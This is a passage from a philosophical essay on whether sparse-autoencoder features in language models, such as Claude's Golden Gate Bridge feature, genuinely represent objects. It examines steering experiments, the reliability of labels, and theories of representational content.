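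The other three conditions narrow this down. Yetman illustrates the exploitability condition with a street map of Toronto. Someone who finds their way with the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who mops up spilled milk with it does not. The role condition excludes information that makes no difference to the relevant behaviour. The map also carries information about the inks available at the factory that printed it, but a driver navigating with it does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink for that driver.

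Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt it. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes. An account of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but a single explanation covers them all if the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it. The doorbell needs no such explanation, because it does the same thing in response to the same cause every time. However, Yetman concedes that robustness has no fixed threshold and depends on the task and the environment. A doorbell works in rain and sunshine and for tall and short visitors, so the conditions for representation exclude it only if we decide that this range is too narrow to count.

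Harding ties a representation to one task, but Yetman does not, because a map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city. Harding also requires that a representation could be wrong, because she wants to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman does not require this, and replies that accuracy alone explains neither, since a driver who always held a perfect map upside down would consistently get lost.

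### The bridge feature under the four conditions

The bridge feature meets the information condition. The bridge is rare in ordinary text but, judging by Claude 3 Opus's ratings, almost always present when the feature is strongly active. The feature's activity and the bridge's presence are therefore not independent, so their mutual information is above zero. Templeton and colleagues did not calculate the amount, which would also depend on how often the feature is inactive when the bridge is present.

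There is also good evidence for exploitability. A very powerful probe might extract information that the model itself cannot, so Yetman recommends small, simple probes. The autoencoder's encoder meets that standard because it finds the feature with one weighted sum and a cut-off at zero. The model's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they could detect the same direction, and steering confirms that they respond to it.

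Steering is also the main evidence for the role condition. It shows that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but the published demonstration pushed the feature far beyond its normal range. It therefore doesn't show whether the feature contributes at its usual strength when Claude answers an ordinary question about the bridge. For other features, Templeton and colleagues have evidence closer to normal use. They estimated how much each feature contributed to Claude's output when it worked through code containing an addition function, and a feature for addition was among the top ten. They also pushed the code error feature down as well as up. When they pushed it down, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug were not there.

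The behaviour condition has had the weakest test. Claude can discuss the bridge robustly across many languages and contexts, but the condition requires that information carried by this feature enables it to do so. The obvious experiment is to switch the feature off and ask Claude where the bridge is, what colour it is and which strait it crosses. If the answers got worse while answers about Alcatraz and the Brooklyn Bridge stayed the same, the feature would meet the condition. The demonstration in which Claude called itself the bridge is poor evidence here because that answer isn't competent behaviour.

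The result might not be clear. As the London boroughs example showed, a model can handle a subject competently without a known feature for it. It might also manage without the bridge feature by relying on others. Yetman points out that neural networks are full of such redundancy, and that a state can be a real cause of some behaviour even if the behaviour survives its removal, just as lightning can help burn down a house that a kitchen fire would have destroyed anyway. An experimenter would therefore have to remove several features, both separately and together.

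Yetman writes that the features of Claude 3 Sonnet "appear to satisfy all four conditions", but adds that there is no room for a detailed analysis. This is a reasonable guess for the bridge feature. The first two conditions are well supported, but support for the other two depends on extrapolating from an extreme setting to normal use.

### A functional analogue of a concept

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same results. They start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. A language model's training data refers to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", in hundreds of languages and perhaps in photographs. Connecting all of these to a single internal state helps the model predict what comes next in each case. Training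 also favours distinguishing this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves the predictions.

They then use the experiments to argue that Claude has learned such a state. The feature responds to varied presentations of the bridge. Its activity peaks only for this bridge, so it is not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. Steering shows that the feature affects the output. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, because a person's concept of the bridge also groups together different encounters with it and affects what the person says.

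The evidence that the feature responds to varied descriptions is weaker than this argument suggests. The five excerpts that Templeton and colleagues list from the feature's strongest activations all include the name "Golden Gate Bridge", and the Wikipedia sentences give the bridge's name in other languages. A state that responded only to the name and its translations would pass these tests. The photographs are better evidence, as is Beckmann and Queloz's report that the feature responds to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF". A direct test would compare the feature's response to descriptions that never name the bridge with its response to similar descriptions of other bridges.

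Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who accepts every measurement. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated source uses internal variables, and if it compresses the data efficiently, those variables must correlate with the things that generated the data. People write about the Golden Gate Bridge, so a good predictor of their writing will contain a variable correlated with the bridge. The sceptic concludes that finding this variable doesn't show that it is about the bridge in the way a person's concept is.

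They answer that the feature is more than a passive correlate, because changing it changes what Claude writes. This rules out variables that correlate with the bridge but that the model ignores. But the sceptic's variables also affect a program's output. A program that forecasts rain might rely on an internal variable correlated with air pressure, and altering that variable would alter the forecast. The sceptic can therefore accept that the bridge feature has a causal role and still deny that it is about anything. The two sides then agree about the experiments but disagree about step 3.

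Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes what else a sceptic might want. Wu grants that some theories count any statistical encoding of data as a representation, but is interested in a richer kind with three marks. The state is directed at a particular target, the system's use of it is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards. A system can have high mutual information with something in its environment and lack all three. For the second mark, Wu contrasts sensitivity to what a state is about with sensitivity to its position in a statistical space. Steering can't distinguish between these, because it moves the activations to a new position.

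The bridge feature is therefore easier to defend as a functional analogue of a concept than as a full concept. Beckmann and Queloz claim an analogue, writing that the feature "sustains comparison with human concepts" in several significant respects, and a sceptic can accept that. However, they overstate the support they draw from Yetman's conditions. They present these as requirements that a feature must meet to count as a representation, and connect them to success at a task. Yetman calls the conditions sufficient, leaves open whether they are necessary, and rejects the connection with success.

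### Text or world

The bridge feature could meet all four of Yetman's conditions and still have the wrong label. Yetman lets *z* be anything, including a property of the system's input, and takes no position on whether language models represent only text or also the world beyond it.

Suppose we replace *z* with either "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature carries information about both. Claude's behaviour towards the bridge consists of writing about it, so the same outputs count as behaviour related to the bridge and to text about it. The role condition excluded ink from the map's content because the driver did nothing related to ink, but much of what Claude does relates to text. The candidate "the Golden Gate Bridge and things associated with it" would meet the conditions in the same way. Since the conditions are sufficient, a feature that met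 them for all three candidates would represent all three, but the label mentions only one.

The information condition is especially easy to meet even when a label is wrong. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time. On negated versions of the statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that the activations did still carry information about truth, if only indirectly. Cells in the visual cortex similarly respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain then treats their signals as information about objects. This fairly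 defends the claim that the activations carry information, but it would not justify the label "truth".

Othello-GPT is a better-tested case than the bridge feature. Li and colleagues trained this small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains why this was not enough to show that the model represented the board. The activations might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. Nanda and colleagues addressed this worry by editing the activations to flip a disc from one player to the other. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

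Li and colleagues needed complex probes to find the discs' colours. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with simple linear ones after they changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one pair of labels into the other, so the model's activations carry information about both. But the directions in those activations matched the players' point of view rather than the black and white that a spectator sees.

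## What steering a feature shows

When Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations, its moves changed to fit the edited board. The second premise of the argument from activation and steering relies on a similar edit. Researchers amplified the bridge feature, and Claude then talked about the bridge. How much this result supports depends on exactly what the researchers changed.

### The intervention step by step

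At each token, Templeton and colleagues interrupted Claude 3 Sonnet at its middle layer and did the following:

1. They ran the encoder on the activations, **x**, to get the activity of every feature.
2. They ran the decoder to get the rebuilt activations, **r**, and kept the error, **x** − **r**, which is whatever the dictionary fails to capture.
3. They replaced one feature's activity, *a*, with a chosen value, *v*, and left the other features as they were.
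4. They ran the decoder again with the new value.
5. They added the error back and let the later layers continue from the result.

Without the last step they would also have removed up to 35% of the variance in the activations, and a change in the output might have come from that loss. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the five steps reduce to one sum:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + (v - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

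Suppose the feature's highest recorded activity is 5 and the researchers choose ten times that, so *v* is 50. They add 50 times the feature's direction to the activations on a token where the feature is inactive, and 47 times on a token where its activity is 3. They can also choose a value below zero, which the encoder never produces, to push the activations the opposite way.

During steering, the feature has the same activity on every token, so it no longer carries information about the text. Steering can show how the direction affects later layers, but evidence about what the feature tracks has to come from runs without steering.

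### The original demonstrations

Templeton and colleagues raised the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. They also steered a feature labelled "Transit infrastructure", which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. When they asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, Claude normally suggested walking. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

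Anthropic also put the steered bridge model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the edit as "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with instructing the model to play a part. The edit was precise in that it changed the activations along a single direction, but it made the bridge turn up in replies to most questions.

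Steering other features had more specific effects. When Templeton and colleagues raised the code error feature on a program without bugs, Claude made up an error message. When they raised the addition feature on code that didn't add anything, Claude treated the code as if it did.

Scaling Monosemanticity's best argument for its labels is still that they were written only from activating texts, yet predicted the effects of steering in conversations where the features would otherwise have been inactive. If the feature labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge had actually represented coastal fog, steering it should have made Claude talk about the weather. Instead, Claude talked about the bridge.

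However, the test was fairly lenient. The researchers read the outputs and judged that the effects were consistent with the labels, but many labels might be consistent with the same output. Two features with different labels both made Claude mention a bridge. A reader who saw only the answer about the grocery store, which came from steering the transit feature, would be more likely to guess "bridges" than "transit infrastructure". A stricter test would give the steered outputs to people who hadn't seen the label and ask them to write one.

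### Repeating the work on Llama 3.1

Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used ready-made autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for all 32 layers, and labels that another language model had written from texts that activated the features. Their standard was Freiesleben's two conditions, that a feature respond to the labelled concept and that it also change that concept's role in the output.

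The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering it worked in both directions. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late layers.

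Many other features did not behave as expected. The coefficients below multiply the feature's direction, so they are not on the same scale as Anthropic's, which are multiples of a feature's maximum.

| Label of the feature | Start of the text | Coefficient | Change in the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | 1 | baseball became soccer |
| the same | the same | 2 | baseball became tennis |
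| references to the effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 5 | margarita became coffee |
| the same | the same | 6 and 8 | margarita became hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| references to pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | 2, 5 and 10 | hummingbird became American robin |
| references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | a sentence about camera settings | −10 | the word "exposure" disappeared |
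| references to coffee (layer 29) | a sentence about a funeral | −20 | "coffin" disappeared and "casket" appeared |

The tennis and tea results show how much the outcome can depend on steering strength. Someone who tried only a coefficient of 1 would have concluded that the tennis feature was about soccer. The pigeon result is a weaker objection, because a robin falls under "airborne topics".

In the last two rows the label was wrong, but steering the feature affected the same text that activated it. The layer 29 feature was active on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee", and pushing it down removed words that begin with those letters. The "exposure" feature was active on that word in photography as well as in safety advice, and steering it affected the word in both. Another feature, labelled "Morocco", was active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing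 "mor". These cases support the idea that what activates a feature is a guide to what it does, even when its label is wrong.

Labels also did not reliably distinguish features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on them. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets of terms. Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects when steered. One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

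The labels didn't show how context affected the features' activity. A feature labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Some features were far more active on the marker that opens every text than on anything else. Two of these, labelled as about money and weight loss, still steered the output towards those topics, although less predictably than other features. So a feature can pass a steering test for its label even when its strongest activity is unrelated to that label.

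Ronge and colleagues looked for counterexamples and did not measure how common they are. They steered a small model, using one random seed and dictionaries about a thousandth the size of the one that contains the bridge feature. Better dictionaries and better labels might remove many of the failures. But the failures were easy to find, and nothing in the labels distinguished the good features from the bad ones.

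### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

A label written from activating texts names a topic, which may not be enough to predict a feature's effect. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in 2024 when they studied how steering 29 features affected social bias. As Ronge and colleagues describe the study, raising a feature for "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a standard test of bias. But steering features whose labels concerned discrimination could change the model's answers on the subject without predictably making them more or less biased. Durmus and colleagues recommended treating labels as hypotheses.

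Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature's inputs and outputs match. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two models in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each feature, they calculated which 20 tokens its direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how likely tokens from the list became.

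Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and high output scores were mostly in the last third. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but turning it up had no sensible effect before the model began to repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A label based on the tokens that activated this feature most would probably not have mentioned hair.

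But these scores count particular tokens, and a feature can respond to a subject without responding to one set of words. Most features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, though Ronge and colleagues found steering most effective there. The bridge feature also comes from a middle layer, so both its scores might be low even if its label were right.

The distinction helps to explain a disappointing result for autoencoders. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Arad and colleagues give these scores for two layers of the larger Gemma model:

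| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
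| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from choosing better features. But at layer 31, most of the gain over AxBench's figure appeared when they repeated the test without selecting features. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or unstable ratings might explain this. Selecting features raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 and from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20.

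Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they found the tag that best matched the posts on which it was active, considering both specificity and sensitivity. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, but below prompting.

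Jørgensen and Hansen also discarded features with low output scores, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference. Labels based only on inputs were therefore enough to predict the effects of these features. This supports the argument from activation and steering, at least for features that fit a topic unusually well. The usual automatic labels, which they also tested, did much worse.

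Some features have a function that neither kind of label describes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) inferred what features do from the model's weights, without collecting activating texts. They compared the encoder's weights with the model's input tokens to find what activates a feature, and the feature's direction with the output tokens to find what it promotes. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

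Liu and Deng also compared each direction with the next layer's attention heads, the parts of the model that move information from one token to another. Some features strongly affected which earlier tokens a head drew on, or led later tokens to draw on the token where the feature was active. When Liu and Deng removed these features during a run, attention changed far more than when they removed other features of similar size. If a feature like this were active mainly on text about bridges, the label "bridge" would describe when it is active but leave out its effect on attention.

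### A direction that the model never uses

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label. An artificial case shows why steering alone can't do so. Suppose a computer search adjusts the numbers in a direction until adding it to Claude's activations makes Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but Claude's activations never contain a noticeable amount of this direction when it processes ordinary text, about the bridge or anything else.

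The direction would do as well on the steering test as the bridge feature did. But it has never contributed to Claude's normal answers, so Claude has not been using it to represent the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues made the nearest real comparison. For seven concepts where steering a feature had already worked, they built directions by averaging the model's activations on one or two texts that involved the concept and subtracting the average on texts that did not. These directions worked as well as the features for two concepts and gave no useful results for the other five. The comparison favoured features, because the team had picked cases in which features succeeded. On AxBench, directions built in much the same way scored higher than unselected autoencoder features. Such directions come from the model's own activations, so they are less artificial than the engineer's, but they show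 that a direction can steer a model towards a topic without being in any dictionary.

A defender of the label can reply that the engineer's direction does not satisfy the first premise because, unlike the bridge feature, it is never active when Claude reads about the bridge. The autoencoder also found the bridge feature without any information about Claude's output, while the engineer chose a direction for its effect on that output. A direction that appears with the bridge is very unlikely to produce talk of the bridge by coincidence. A much better explanation is that training shaped the later layers to use what the earlier layers supply. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that such matches extend beyond a few famous examples.

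This is a good reply, and it makes the engineer's direction a poor model of the bridge feature, but a smaller error is still possible. Suppose the later layers actually respond to a direction at 45 degrees to the bridge feature's. Adding the feature's direction would then add about 71% as much of the direction they respond to. Text about the bridge would activate the feature and steering would work, even though Claude used a neighbouring direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that makes this worry more serious. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with encoders or decoders frozen at random starting values edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

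### Features at their normal strength

Even if Claude uses the bridge feature's direction, setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation is far from ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a feature's observed range to get interesting results, and at around a hundred times the maximum Claude typically produced nonsense. They suspect that high values are necessary because related features normally act together. The phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activates features for the word "bridge", for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the names of particular bridges and for famous landmarks. An experimenter may have to push one feature much harder than usual to get the effect of the whole group. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", and a large push can also have effects that a small one doesn't, because the later layers don't respond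 in simple proportion to their input.

A natural check on a feature's label is to remove the feature where it is active and see how the model's output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Claude correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became relative to "Albany", Claude's next most likely capital. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature had little effect in a similar sentence about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the answer is Boston.

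This is better evidence than steering provides that features do what their labels suggest, because the features were at their normal strength and the California feature mattered only where the answer depended on California. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they reported no such test of the bridge feature. They also found that strong activity was a poor guide to how much a feature affected the answer. The Lakers feature, for example, was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12.

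Hoang and colleagues removed features at normal strength on a larger scale, using the smaller Gemma model and three kinds of autoencoder. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which pairs of words went with which label. Removing nine features that were almost always active during this task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were similar in frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The first nine therefore contributed to the model's normal performance.

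They then removed single features in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always pushed the output the same way, the changes would line up along one direction. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, the changes lined up for 5 of 7,715 in one dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third.

This is roughly what one should expect of a feature that represents a country, though it may look bad for labels. Removing "France" ought to make "Paris" less likely in a sentence about capitals and "French" less likely in a sentence about languages. A feature that always promoted the same words would look more like a feature for those words than for the country. The finding does make the original demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, less informative, because the feature had much the same effect there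 whatever the question, while in ordinary use its effect probably varies with the question, as the California feature's did.

### Talk of the bridge and use of its name

Steering can change which words a model uses without changing the subject. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature, Llama still described a coffin at the funeral but used the word "casket". Arad and colleagues studied a feature that was active on the word "contact". Amplifying it made Gemma write "lenses" repeatedly, because "lenses" often follows "contact". That feature affects which word comes next and may have nothing to do with the idea of contact.

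Golden Gate Claude mentioned the toll, the fog and the cars as well as the bridge's name. The feature therefore affects other things Claude has learned about the bridge, and probably does more than promote the three words "Golden Gate Bridge". However, "toll", "fog" and "cars" often occur near that name, and a feature that promoted this whole group of words might produce the same love story.

Switching the bridge feature off, which is the missing test of Yetman's behaviour condition, would also help here. If the feature controls only the name, Claude should still be able to describe a red suspension bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay, just as Llama could still describe a coffin. But these descriptions would be text, as is Claude's statement that it is the bridge, whether or not that statement counts as a false belief about itself. Steering gives no direct way to tell whether the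 feature concerns the bridge or what people have written about it.

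## What fixes whether a feature is about the bridge, its name or text about it

Step 4 of the argument from activation and steering is that the feature represents the bridge. Even if the feature does represent something, at least four candidates fit much of the evidence:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the name "Golden Gate Bridge"
- text about the bridge, whatever words it uses
- San Francisco landmarks in general, with the bridge as the leading example

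The experiments give the clearest evidence against the name, because the feature also responds to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it. The feature might still be about the name in any language together with the usual view of the towers. The third candidate has to be widened to "text about the bridge or pictures of it" to cover the photographs. The fourth explains why the feature responds to other landmarks at all, but not why it responds to them so much more weakly than to the bridge.

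It is more sensible to read strong activity in the feature as a sign that the passage is about the bridge than as a sign that the bridge is nearby. A smoke alarm is right when there is smoke nearby, but a feature judged that way would be wrong almost every time, because Claude reads about the bridge in a data centre. The feature is more like a library's subject card. A card filed under "Golden Gate Bridge" is correct if the book is about the bridge, so it describes the book and also refers to the bridge.

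The feature could therefore be about both the bridge and text about it, since it could classify text by a subject in the world. Or it might only pick out a class of texts that people happen to describe as being about the bridge. A spam filter, for example, can pick out emails about lottery prizes without referring to any lottery.

### An invented count

Measures of fit don't settle which label is right. In an invented example, a researcher has 10,000 passages. One hundred mention the bridge, and another hundred mention other San Francisco landmarks. The feature is active on 95 of the first hundred, 20 of the second and no others.

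The label "bridge" has a specificity of 95 out of 115 and a sensitivity of 95 out of 100. The label "landmark" covers both groups, so its specificity is 115 out of 115 and its sensitivity is 115 out of 200. The mutual information for "bridge" is 0.067 bits, the drop in uncertainty from 0.081 bits to 0.014.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.067 |
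| landmark | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.071 |
| one of these 115 passages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.091 |

"Landmark" has higher specificity and mutual information, and "bridge" has higher sensitivity. The harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, another common measure, is 0.88 for "bridge" and 0.73 for "landmark". So the researcher can get either label by choosing which score to use.

The scores also depend on which passages are used. In a collection of travel guides with 100 passages about the bridge and 1,000 about other landmarks, a feature with the same response rates would be active on 95 of the bridge passages and 200 of the others. The specificity of "bridge" would fall to 0.32, even though the feature had not changed.

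The last row of the table is the most awkward because the label that fits best is a list of the passages that activated the feature. If the best fit determined the content, the feature could never activate on the wrong passage. And if all of the first hundred passages use the bridge's name, the labels "the bridge", "the name" and "text about the bridge" apply to the same passages and get the same scores.

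### Dogs, horses and rabbits

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty in the last row the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but that a horse also causes in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about either dogs or poorly lit horses, and the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. Yet we would like to say that they mistook a horse for a dog. In the invented example, the 20 landmark passages correspond to the horse.

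Fodor also pointed out that a cause is a chain of causes. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the brain state, which depends on all of them. The chain leading to the bridge feature is longer. It runs from the bridge to people who saw it, to writers who may only have read about it, to a passage, to tokens and to the activations of earlier layers. Correlation doesn't show which link the feature is about.

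Landau and Keren use these points against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024, citing evidence that large models, even ones trained on different kinds of data, increasingly represent the same inputs as similar to each other. They suggested that the models are converging because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this convergence can't explain why a state represents one thing rather than another. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared after they corrected for this. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found closely correlated Arabic script features in two separately trained models, which is good evidence that both models learned the same thing but isn't evidence of what the features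 are about.

W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation, "rabbit", fits every occasion, but so do "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Asking whether this gavagai is the same one as before doesn't settle the matter, because the linguist has to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Fodor believed that states like the one in his example have a definite content, which a good theory should identify. Quine concluded that in such cases there is no further fact to find, a thesis he called the indeterminacy of translation.

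Steering a feature is a bit like asking the speakers more questions. Golden Gate Claude's love story about a car can be read as about the bridge or about a series of brief stages in the bridge's existence. An investigator can ignore that choice because the two readings are right on exactly the same occasions. The choice among the four candidates for the bridge feature matters, because some passages would fit one candidate but not another.

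### What a state is supposed to respond to

Teleosemantic theories answer Fodor by using a state's history to distinguish what it is supposed to respond to from what it does respond to. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. Usually these are flies, and frogs that caught flies left more offspring. A speck of dirt can trigger the same brain state as a fly. But catching dirt never helped a frog survive, so dirt doesn't help explain why frogs have that state, and the frog is making a mistake when dirt triggers it.

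Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give an example closer to a single feature. Neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. A neuron that fires when there is no edge, or fails to fire when there is one, misrepresents the scene.

The main theories disagree about which part of the causal chain determines what a state is about. For Ruth Millikan, it is the systems that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach do their job only if what the frog catches is edible, so on her view the state is about food. For Karen Neander, it is the mechanism that produces the state. Evolution selected that mechanism to respond to something small, dark and moving, so the state is about that, and a speck that looks right causes no error at this stage. For Nicholas Shea, it is the outcomes that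 made the behaviour persist. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists three processes that count for Shea: natural selection, contributing to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Frogs kept snapping because the things they caught were flies, or were nutritious, so a frog fails when it catches something that isn't.

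Neander's approach suggests that the bridge feature is about what earlier layers respond to, such as names, descriptions and pictures of the bridge. Millikan's suggests that it is about whatever must be true for later layers to use the feature successfully. Steering suggests that later layers respond to the feature by making words such as "toll" and "fog" more likely. In a passage about the prison on Alcatraz, "toll" is usually a bad prediction. If weak activity there tends to make the later layers' predictions worse, then on Millikan's approach the activity is an error and "landmark" is the wrong label.

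An experimenter could test this by switching the feature off in passages about Alcatraz. If Claude's predictions improved, the feature's activity there was probably a mistake. If they got worse, responding to Alcatraz was probably part of what training had favoured. The test isn't conclusive, because a feature's present usefulness is only indirect evidence of its history, but it could distinguish between two labels that the invented count could not.

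### What training rewards

A language model's history is its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. They think training on text can satisfy the first condition, because people who deal with the world write the text. Human knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also depends on long chains of instruments, books and testimony.

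The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a model predicts the next token of a text. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Directions that improve the predictions tend to last, so they acquire a function, but the procedure checks the predictions only against text.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Similarly, if someone painted the Golden Gate Bridge green overnight, a feature that led the model to predict "orange" would still be doing what pre-training had rewarded. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict text in an elaborate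 artificial language whose words referred to nothing. A feature whose function is to predict text may therefore have content only about text.

A model whose task is to predict text could still have internal states that are about the world, because it might use facts about the world as a step towards its prediction. Williams gives the example of a model imitating someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then alter the answer, and its internal states in the first step could be about the capitals.

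Chatbots usually go through a second stage of training, called fine-tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers, another network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if this process favours true answers, states that help produce them survive because they carry information about the world. Williams agrees that fine-tuning can give a model the task of answering truthfully. On this view, the bridge feature could be about the bridge if fine-tuning preserved it because it helped produce true answers about the bridge.

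Grindrod objects that models produce impressive text before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if such a relatively marginal procedure gave content to what had none. But a small event can change a function, as when a company in Dennett's example chooses a coin machine for use in Panama.

A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard about the move to Kraków would prefer "Warsaw". Williams contrasts pre-training, which favours true statements only because they tend to be common in text, with fine-tuning, in which an answer's truth helps to cause the reward. But fine-tuning still leaves a gap between the raters' beliefs and the world. This is the same kind of gap as the one between text and the world, though it may be narrower, especially if the raters check their facts.

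Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's online summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, objected that engineers tune simple industrial controllers, like language models, to guide successful behaviour, and that a person judges the success of both. If that judgement makes a feature's content derived, the content comes from the raters instead of the labellers. But the raters judge answers and never see the feature. A breeder who keeps the dogs that are best at finding truffles doesn't interpret their brain states, and a brain state that helps a dog find truffles can be about truffles whatever the breeder thinks of it. Raters can likewise help give a feature a function without deciding what it represents.

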